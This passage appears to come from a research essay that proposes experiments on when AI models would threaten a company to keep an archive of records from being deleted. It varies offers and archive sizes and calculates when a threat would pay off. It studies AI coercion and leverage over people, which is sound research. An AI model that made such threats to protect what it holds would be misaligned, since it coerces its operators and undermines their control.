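The first two would test different causes of restraint. Suppose a threat has a 20 per cent chance of working. A model that maximised the average number of records saved would make the threat if the offer saved a tenth of them, but not if it saved half. A risk-averse model with square-root utility would accept either offer, because even when offered a tenth it would make the threat only if the chance of success were above about 32 per cent. A model that made threats equally often whatever the company offered would not be weighing its options in this way.

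The archive size at which a model starts making threats would show how strong its inhibitions are. Suppose the offer saves half the records, a threat has an 80 per cent chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves none, and the model weighs making a threat as equal to losing 60 records. The threat saves an extra 30 per cent of the archive on average, so the model should make it only if the archive holds more than 200 records. A model that refused at every size would have a much firmer rule against threats, at least within the range tested.

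Some versions of the test should involve no deletion, to show how often the model makes threats without any reason to. Others should describe an equally alarming loss unrelated to the model's job, to test whether frightening language alone is enough to prompt threats. The experimenter should also let the model propose its own response. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation, and often combined the listed options or added conditions to them.

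This experiment would be large but feasible. The three variables make 32 versions. To detect a rise in threats from 20 to 30 per cent of runs between two versions, with the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 290 runs of each, or roughly 9,300 runs per model. By comparison, Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from their eight models.

The archive would still be imaginary, and what happened to it might not matter to the model. Experimenters could make the loss slightly more real by making the model's computing time for a later task depend on its choice. They could also test systems with different training to see whether restraint came from the offer or from a general refusal to make threats.

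If models made far fewer threats when the company offered to save more of the archive, that would support giving AI systems something worth keeping. If they made just as many threats when accepting the offer would save nine tenths of the records as when it would save none, better offers would probably do little to restrain them. Developers would then have to rely on training models to treat threats as unacceptable, whatever they stood to lose.
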